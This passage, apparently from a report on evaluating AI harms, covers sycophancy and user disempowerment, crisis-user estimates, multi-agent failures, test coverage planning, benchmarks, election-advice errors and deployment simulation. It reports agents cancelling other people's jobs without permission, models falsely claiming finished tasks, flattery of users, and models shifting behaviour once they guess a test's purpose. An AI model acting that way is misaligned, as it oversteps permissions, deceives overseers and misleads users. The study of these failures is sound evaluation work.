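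The study also supports the idea that user approval can mislead developers. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret.

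Human ratings don't automatically lead to worse models, however. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. A preference model predicts which answers people would prefer, and developers use it as a reward signal. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering, so training with this standard signal wouldn't remove the behaviour.

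The rates are approximate. Another Claude model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for such a rare category, because it counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement, which could overstate the rates. The first screening step had the opposite effect, since it discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

### What the transcripts can't show about cause

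If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them is 76,000. The study didn't track users across conversations, so those 76,000 could come from nearly as many people or from a much smaller number who return throughout the day.

The study also had no comparison group. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years before he opened the app, and he could have found people to agree with him on a web forum. The transcript can show that Claude confirmed the delusion, but it would take a controlled trial to show whether he would have been better off without Claude. But harm also goes unrecorded when the person never returns to complain, so the researchers think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low.

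Trends are even easier to misread. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. This timing doesn't establish that the new models caused the rise, which continued over several months instead of coming in one jump. The people who gave ratings may also have changed.

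Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 500 of these they complain about simple errors, and 40 of the others have disempowerment potential, which is 4% of the total. A better model then makes fewer errors, so only 100 users complain about them and the number of rated conversations falls to 600. The share with disempowerment potential rises to 40/600, or 6.7%, although nobody is any more disempowered than before.

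People talked more about high-risk subjects as the year went on, but that alone doesn't explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Several of these causes probably acted together, and the data can't separate them.

### People in crisis

The shares below are OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users may be in serious difficulty, published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The numbers of people are based on two totals for weekly users, about 800 million (roughly the total at the time) and 1.2 billion (from the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap*).

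| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | People among 800 million | People among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

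The last column assumes that the 2025 shares still hold. They may not, because both the models and the people using them have changed. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*) and more than a billion in September 2026 (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*).

These figures estimate how many users show each sign, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Any group of a billion people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will get help sooner because a chatbot gave them the number of a crisis line. The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low estimates a lot. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users as suicidal, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%.

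If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of 1.8 million suicidal users, 18,000 people would get a bad response in a single week. OpenAI's tests suggest that its models have improved. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. For emotional reliance, compliance rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail, so the remaining 9% and 3% are not failure rates in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

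OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard tests for future releases about six months after the GPT-4o episode. Its September 2026 benchmark, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, covers emergencies and also everyday subjects such as stress and difficult relationships, where slow harm seems more likely to start.

### When every submission is legitimate

Harm can also build up in an institution. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public consultation in which every submission comes from a real person with a verified identity, but chatbots have made submissions easy to write. The example of an invented town illustrates what is lost.

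Suppose a town of 10,000 residents is discussing two proposals. One would close a school, which 500 people care about deeply. The other would rename a park, which 50 people care about deeply. Everyone else has a mild opinion. When a letter takes an evening to write, 40% of those who care deeply and 1% of the rest send one. When a chatbot can write it in two minutes, the shares rise to 80% and 20%.

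| | School | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Letters without chatbots | 295 | 120 |
| Share from people who care deeply | 68% | 17% |
| Letters with chatbots | 2,300 | 2,030 |
| Share from people who care deeply | 17% | 2% |

Without chatbots, the school decision draws about two and a half times as many letters as the park decision, and the council can see which one would upset people. With chatbots, it draws only 13% more. Reading the letters more closely won't help much, because people with only a mild interest now send arguments as polished as those of a desperate parent. At six minutes a letter, the reading also takes more than 430 hours instead of about 40.

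Each resident still has a good reason to write to the council, and perhaps to write twice, even though replies get slower for everybody. Councils may respond with fees, complicated forms or faster treatment for those who pay, all of which favour people with time or money. They can also use AI to sort the letters, but then sorting mistakes affect who gets heard.

One could see the new letters as an improvement because they include mild opinions. The older system favoured residents who had free time and wrote well, so it was never a fair sample of the town. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that such channels have long favoured organised and wealthy groups. The damage comes from officials who still treat volume and polish as signs of concern. A council could instead ask a few hundred randomly chosen residents how much they care, and the number of letters sent would not distort the results.

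Taiwan tried something similar in 2024, when fake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media. It assembled 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online discussion rooms. Their proposals led to a law, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The case shows that a government can consult the public without counting letters, but the 94% is another before-and-after figure, and it concerns the law more than how citizens arrived at it.

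### Harm that better alignment won't prevent

A developer could do little to restore the old meaning of those letters except build a model that refuses to help people write to their council. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call such a risk alignment-independent, where alignment means the methods developers use to make a model safe, helpful and faithful to their intentions. However well these methods work, writing that takes little effort to produce will strain any office that has to read everything it receives. Alignment also does not remove the risk when plausible claims about politics appear faster than journalists can check them, or when governments need fewer people as workers and soldiers and so have less reason to listen to them.

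Alignment methods may also create risks. Training that penalises controversial answers may narrow the range of ideas a model expresses. Training that rewards a model for satisfying users can make it agree with whatever they already think. A government that buys a model also gets its developer's judgements about which topics and framings are acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

Some problems fall between these groups. When a benefits office uses AI to reject a claim, the model's written reasons may not match what produced the decision. Better alignment research could make those reasons more accurate, but it wouldn't give an appeals court time to review millions of decisions or force a company to open its records.

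If a test before release showed that a model flatters its users, the developer could retrain it, but with the letters the developer could only warn the council.

Effects on public opinion are particularly hard to measure because two opposing changes can occur together. People who rely on the same few models may come to use the same arguments, while their private conversations with those models harden the different beliefs they started with. If the left-leaning half of a country's voters moves five points to the left and the right-leaning half moves five points to the right, the two halves are ten points further apart, but the average hasn't changed.

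Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues believe that all the failure modes they describe are already visible to some degree, but their clearest examples involve people acting in bad faith. In January 2024, fake calls in President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire. After the 2020 election, before modern chatbots existed, activists sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County had to take staff away from running elections. These cases are good evidence that institutions can be overwhelmed, but weaker evidence that ordinary people using AI for ordinary purposes have overwhelmed one.

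### Earlier alarms, and the capacity to adapt

Societies did adjust to the printing press and the internet, and there's good reason to expect they will adjust to AI too. Officials may need only a year or two to learn that a polished letter means nothing. Some past fears were also exaggerated, such as the fear that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in a "filter bubble" of agreeable opinions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research finding that the algorithms had small effects, and that people were less divided by ideology online than in their face-to-face social networks.

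That record is a reason to doubt confident predictions, including theirs. They reply that a chatbot differs from a news feed because it answers objections, adapts to one person and may remember her for years. They also expect change to come faster, leaving institutions years instead of decades to adjust.

More basically, people can adapt only to harm they notice. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI reversed it. But most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them, so they had no reason to change their habits or give the model a thumbs-down. People find it especially hard to recognize during a psychotic episode that a chatbot is agreeing with them too readily.

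Adaptation is therefore a reasonable answer to worries about polished letters and obvious flattery, since the people affected can see what is happening. It is much less convincing for advice that feels good but turns out badly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that AI could weaken the institutions that would have to adapt, so that harm would lead to further harm, which is possible but which nobody has measured.

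### Teams in which every agent does its own job

Harm can also emerge from a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as files, calendars and messages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had the records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

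The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and costing no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 patients means treating at least 27 people, so the lowest possible average is (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over savings.

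In one arrangement a single agent wrote the whole program, and in the other a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't talk to one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents', or 16 to 17 more missed patients in a test with 28 cases. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

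A second task reversed the order. The agents built a news recommendation program that had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing Mythos Preview only on the news task would have suggested that the team was almost as careful as the single agent, which was far from true on the sepsis task.

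Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Each agent kept to its assigned part, which is usually what a user wants. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points.

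That adjustment probably makes the explanation look stronger than it is. The researchers used a language model to read the transcripts and record these behaviours, and gave it the number of patients each program missed beforehand. They required it to quote evidence, but those numbers may still have affected which behaviours it recorded. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

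Better evidence comes from changing the teams. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points, slightly more than the advantage of working alone. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

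The researchers also had agents write proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or avoiding sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than single agents did, though most of the other models showed smaller gaps. All the models came from Anthropic. The single agent is only a convenient standard, since a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. But if the hospital tested one agent and then deployed nine, it would get a balance it hadn't chosen.

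### Agents that serve different people

Teams can fail even without a conflict between safety and money, because several agents make the same choice, a form of algorithmic monoculture within a single group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent jobs to two services. They could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose service A and at least two chose service B. If all nine reason alike and choose A, they complete only six. Nine agents choosing at random with the best possible odds would complete 7.4 on average. In two models, groups whose members all received the same number did markedly worse than groups whose members received different numbers, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

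*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies what happens when each agent works for a different person. It builds 77 scenarios in four settings and compares two main arrangements. In one, a single agent serves everyone. In the other, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message one another. The table gives the results for two Claude models.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
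|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The clinic figures cover cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a request, such as eating early because of a medicine. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

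Larger groups of agents often did less. When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The average number of active agents fell from between two and three to between one and two, while four times as many people waited for results. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so training agents only on the group's results might teach them to interfere.

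Some of the failures had simple causes. When the personal assistants placed an order or booking, the special request had been sent to the responsible agent at least 94% of the time, but the agent had received it in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

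These results suggest that the software around the agents can matter as much as the model. The comparison with a single agent also seems a little unfair, because that agent had everyone's information in one place. Pooling information this way isn't always possible when people want an assistant that is loyal to them or keeps their affairs private. When strangers' agents meet in a booking system, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a leader or write the rules.

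Testing such groups takes a lot of compute. One run through 74 of the scenarios, with Opus 5 agents that could message one another, used about 3.4 billion tokens. A developer would have to repeat the run many times to measure a failure rate, then do the same for groups that mix its agents with those of other companies.

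## Choosing the scenarios and populations to test

A developer that can't test everything has to choose what to test. Coverage is how much of the range of situations and populations in real use a set of tests represents, expressed as a share.

The share of use that a test covers depends on whether one counts conversations or languages. Suppose 60% of a model's conversations are in English and the rest are in 99 other languages. A test in English alone covers 60% of conversations but only 1% of languages. Covering 60% of conversations may satisfy the developer, but a health ministry in Cambodia can't use the results to judge how the model performs in Khmer.

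A test plan has to vary at least six things, because changing any of them can turn a good answer into a bad one.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Language and place | A person in crisis in Kenya needs the number of a Kenyan helpline |
| User's traits and state of mind | A nurse and a 14-year-old ask the same question about sleeping pills |
| Task and stakes | A wrong number spoils a quiz answer or causes an overdose |
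| Length of conversation and memory | A model gives in only when the user repeats a false claim for the tenth time |
| Tools | A model with web search can look up a deadline that changed last week |
| Product | A company's own app adds instructions and filters that the bare model lacks |

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking grants, points out that slang, coded terms, crisis services and cultural norms differ from place to place, which changes both what users write and what counts as a good response. A test translated from English can therefore score responses incorrectly even if the translation is perfect.

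### 32,000 combinations

If a developer chooses ten languages, eight user groups, twenty tasks, five conversation lengths and four tool settings for a single product, there are 10 × 8 × 20 × 5 × 4 = 32,000 combinations to test. Measuring a failure rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes 250 conversations per combination, or 8 million in total.

Software engineers have the same trouble with programs that have many settings, and they often settle for pairwise testing. In a pairwise design, every value of one dimension appears at least once with every value of each other dimension. There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of a task and a language, and one combination can contain only one of them, so the design needs at least 200 combinations. In this case 200 are also enough:

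1. Number the tasks from 0 to 19 and the languages from 0 to 9, and list all 200 pairs of a task i and a language j.
2. Give each pair the user group whose number is the last digit of i + j. The groups run from 0 to 7, so replace an 8 or a 9 with any group.
3. For the conversation length, take the remainder when i + 2j is divided by 5.
4. For the tool setting, take the remainder when i + 3j is divided by 5. The settings run from 0 to 3, so replace a 4 with any setting.

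Task 7 in language 3, for example, goes with user group 0, length 3 and tool setting 1. At 250 conversations per combination, the whole test takes 50,000 conversations instead of 8 million.

The plan can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only when users over 75 ask about medicine doses in Hausa. The plan includes 200 of the 1,600 combinations of task, language and user group, so it has a seven in eight chance of missing this one. Covering every combination would take at least 400,000 conversations.

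Repeating each combination 250 times is also wasteful if the aim is to find failures first and measure them later. If the developer spreads the same 50,000 conversations at random over all 32,000 combinations, each triple of task, language and user group gets about 31. If the model fails in 20% of the conversations for one triple, the test will contain about six of those failures, with only a 0.2% chance of containing none.

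Someone still has to notice the six failures, and if the model also fails in 2% of all other conversations, they lie among about 1,000 others. A program can search for triples with unusually many failures, since only about one ordinary triple in 20,000 would have six or more by chance. The developer can then run 250 new conversations on the flagged triple to measure its failure rate.

### What to test first

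Even 50,000 conversations leave out most of what people do, so the developer needs priorities. The expected harm from a situation is roughly

harm = number of conversations × failure rate × harm per failure

The number of conversations measures exposure, and the harm per failure measures severity. The developer's uncertainty about the failure rate also matters, because a test is most useful when the range of plausible rates is wide and the harm would differ greatly between the lowest and the highest. The figures below are invented.

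| Situation | Conversations a week | Harm per failure | Plausible failure rate | Possible harm a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming help in English | 10 million | 1 | 1–2% | 100,000–200,000 |
| Medicine doses in Hausa | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5–20% | 10,000–400,000 |
| Film suggestions in Welsh | 5,000 | 0.1 | 1–30% | 5–150 |

If the developer ranked scenarios by exposure alone, programming help would come first, but another test of it could hardly change the developer's mind. The money would be better spent on testing the Hausa questions, because they might do far less harm than programming help or twice as much. The developer also knows little about the Welsh film suggestions, but testing those can wait.

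The accuracy of the calculation depends on guesses about how bad each failure is and how often it happens. People disagree about whether a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as a broken program, and a developer that underestimates a failure rate will rank the situation too low. The calculation should also add up the harm within each society, because otherwise a language with as few speakers as Icelandic will never reach the top of the list. For failures that could each cause a disaster, the chance of even one matters more than the weekly total.

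### Where the list of situations comes from

Medicine has long used reports of harm to decide what to look for. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports to an American database revealed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. A similar database showed that some medical devices failed differently by race, which informed guidance on whom to include in trials. But incident records contain only the harm that somebody noticed and connected to the product.

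Developers can learn what people ask from records of ordinary use, without waiting for complaints. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, used conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant to try Anthropic software that helps developers build tests. The software offered him and a colleague a menu of possible failures before they had reviewed any conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the one it recommended was a real problem. He argues that developers should look at the data before deciding what to test.

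Usage data has gaps too. People may have stopped using a model that served them badly, and a developer often can't see who uses the products that other companies build on its model. Raman and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose which companies they supply, and those companies to disclose information about their users.

Local experts can describe problems that neither kind of record contains. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had people from nine Asian countries look for cultural stereotypes in four models. The participants knew which stereotypes do damage in their own countries, and they drew biased answers from the models in both English and regional languages. Such an exercise is good for finding situations to test, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because people who find a trick that works will keep using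 it.

To compare how a model behaves in different languages, testers have to ask the same things in each. Singapore's AI safety institute led such a test in 2025 with partners from Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and several other places. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two open models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm, and so did the automated grader's reliability compared with human reviewers. Part of an apparent difference between languages can therefore come from the grading. The partners concluded that translators have to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

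### ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tried to cover a much wider range of harms and benefits. They made 809 metrics from 26 sets of criteria, some from existing benchmarks and some from experts who answered an open call. Of these metrics, 460 describe something a model should do, such as encouraging a user to reflect on her own reasoning, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as claiming to love her.

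For each of 809 metrics, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a version for a teenager and one for an adult. This produced 4,854 scenario versions, or 48,540 conversations across ten models. Another language model played the user for up to six turns. At chosen turns, it put pressure on the model under test, for example by stressing a deadline. A judge model then decided whether the behaviour had occurred.

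The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. They differed more in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. They did worst on learning, where they avoided it only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a student with a deadline asked for a thesis and an outline. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also cite a study of ordinary tasks in which the performance of 15 leading models fell by an average of 39% when users spread their instructions over several turns.

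Because the scenarios apply deliberate pressure, the failure rates don't show how often users meet these behaviours in ordinary conversation.

Overall, the models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults, but they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps that a teenager could try alone. The second gap is uncertain because each metric covers only 30 conversations per age group (three scenarios with ten models). A gap of 26.7 points is a difference of eight conversations, and a few gaps that large will arise by chance among 809 metrics. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex test with several turns. By that standard, a single ImpactBench metric can help identify a possible problem, but a larger test is needed to measure it.

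Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the four metrics for which several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be matters of opinion. The experts were less sure about the scenarios. When asked 33 times whether the examples properly tested a metric, they answered yes 20 times, no three times and were unsure ten times.

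The ranking of models needs more caution. The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the two highest-ranked models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna itself. Anthropic's guidance lists having a model grade itself or related models as a common fault in such tests. The ranking also depends on how the results are weighted. Luna comes second at avoiding harmful behaviour if every conversation counts equally, but fourth if each of the 26 sets of criteria counts equally.

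ImpactBench covers many kinds of task, but it has only two age bands, conversations of at most six turns and limited coverage of languages and cultures. It also tested the models through companies' interfaces for software developers, not through the finished products that most people use.

### Testing what voters use

The choice of interface became a public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that in October 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong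 Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the report on the tests, 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. If they were similar, the objection explains little of Claude's result, but the comparison was internal.

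The dispute also affects the overall error rate, which would fall from 13.9% to about 10.6% if the seven chatbots answered equally many questions and Claude on the website erred only one time in ten. With error rates near one in three, about 680 questions through each route would be enough to measure the difference between them to within 5 percentage points.

Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. A test through the developer interface wouldn't include those instructions, so it could miss both the improvement and any new fault they caused.

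Meta had made the same complaint two years earlier. VOA reported that researchers in 2024 judged 51% of chatbots' election answers inaccurate, and that Meta objected because they had used a developer interface instead of its public product. Testers have to use the app itself to support a claim about what voters see in it. They should test the developer interface when the claim is about products that other companies build on the model, though those companies add their own instructions.

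NPR's test shows why the plan should vary conversation length and user traits. Its reporters presented themselves to five chatbots as a liberal, a conservative or an independent voter in New York. All five declined to recommend candidates when first asked. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned being in a hurry, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. A test with one question per conversation would have missed these recommendations, as would a longer test with only the independent voter.

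OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. That figure is useful for estimating exposure, but the sample ended more than a month before the vote, and such requests probably become more common as an election approaches.

Location matters even within one country. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six models by the research organisation ISD, notes that election rules differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a test with ten questions about each would have over 30,000 questions. A tester who samples counties instead must include small ones with unusual rules.

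Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. This doesn't conflict with the 13.9% error rate, because the two tests used different chatbots, questions and definitions of an error. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT's and Google AI's answers were incomplete and inconsistent even as their accuracy improved, so a test that counts only false statements would overstate the progress. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports.

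### What makes a test valid

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Harm can come from answering a harmful request or from answering an innocent one wrongly, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A test made up only of attacks would miss failures on innocent requests. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that people designed.

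A test also has to penalise excessive refusals. A chatbot that declined every question about voting would have made no errors in October, but been useless to anyone who needed to register. Under Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, testers should count harmful help and needless refusals separately, and include both mild and severe cases. Otherwise a model's score can improve because many trivial faults were fixed, while the worst remain.

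Unrealistic scenarios can make a model look worse as well as better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved as agents in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, which put warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the agent's way. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results strongly in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them strongly in the other. A contrived scenario may therefore measure how well a model guesses what the tester wants.

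### What developers leave out

Published evidence suggests that many developers still test a narrow range of situations. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey of generative AI tests up to December 2023. Fewer than 6% of the tests considered how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered its wider context. Those figures are three years old, and ImpactBench is one sign of change.

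*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a broader study by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, compared what developers and outsiders publish about AI's social effects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. It drew on 186 reports from developers, 183 post-release evaluations and interviews with developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly.

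Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from or how it treated the workers who filtered that data. The interviews suggested that companies give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them. Outsiders also usually start after release, when failures have already reached users. The study can't establish how much developers test, because it measures only what they report and some tests may go unpublished.

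A published score doesn't show which scenarios and populations were tested. OpenAI advises evaluators to report the tools, setup and budget behind a result, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends sharing enough information for others to understand a result and use it responsibly. For finding hidden failures, the most useful addition would be a list of what the developer didn't test. For example, a hospital that knows a model hasn't been tested on conversations in Somali can run that test itself.

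### Failures that nobody has thought of

One objection to any such list is that nobody can name the failures that will matter, because people list only the dangers they think of and may miss the worst one. Weidinger and colleagues accept a similar point about medicine, where unexpected side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate before a drug is in use.

However, a tester can find a failure without having predicted it. Nobody had to suspect that the model gave older Hausa speakers bad advice on doses, because the random test of 32,000 combinations included everyone on the list. The test would also have found a failure that affected only teenagers writing poems in Korean.

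This reply works only if the tester can recognise the failure in a transcript. ImpactBench's judge checked each conversation for a single behaviour. If that behaviour was encouraging reflection, a conversation in which the model did so but also invented a medicine would still have passed.

People can read some of the transcripts without a checklist and mark anything that seems wrong. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 300, a random sample of 1,000 has a 96% chance of containing it. At three minutes each, the reading takes 50 hours, which any large developer can manage. The readers also need somebody who will act on a vague complaint. OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

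The objection is also weaker for many of the failures that have already done harm, because people could have named them in advance. Sycophancy was a familiar problem before April 2025, and health researchers knew that Black patients received less care long before anyone checked the algorithm that used costs as a measure of illness. But nobody had made testing for these failures a condition of release.

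A random test varies only the dimensions on its list, so it can miss a failure that depends on something else, such as a user pasting in half a letter from her landlord and forgetting to ask a question. This limitation is most serious when the scenarios are invented. A language model wrote every scenario in ImpactBench, so they include only behavior which that model could generate. Real conversations include behavior that neither a developer nor its model would produce when writing scenarios.

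## Replaying real conversations and simulating users

A company with a popular chatbot can test its next model on the millions of real conversations it already has. In deployment simulation, a developer replays the openings of past conversations to a new model before release and measures its answers. OpenAI published its version of the method in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes five steps.

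1. Choose messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Use an automated auditor to search these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, and fix the instructions that a grader model will use to recognise each kind. The share of answers the grader flags is the forecast for real use.
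5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the current model for a soup recipe and then complained that the soup was too salty. In a replay, the new model receives the request, the old recipe and the complaint, and writes its own reply, which the user never sees. Because the complaint comes from a real conversation, the developer doesn't have to guess that people complain about salt.

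The fifth step involves a forecast that later events can prove wrong, unlike the scores that most safety tests produce. Fixing the graders in step 4 also stops the developer from redefining a failure after seeing the results.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and the other nine mostly concerned deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. A grader looked only at the last answer in each conversation, so the failure rates are per response.

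They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One came from OpenAI's existing tests of new models on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

The researchers could compare replay with the challenging prompts in 27 cases across three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because those prompts had produced no extremist content from any of the models. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. Replay therefore did better only on the large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release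 a model, but 13 cases is a small sample.

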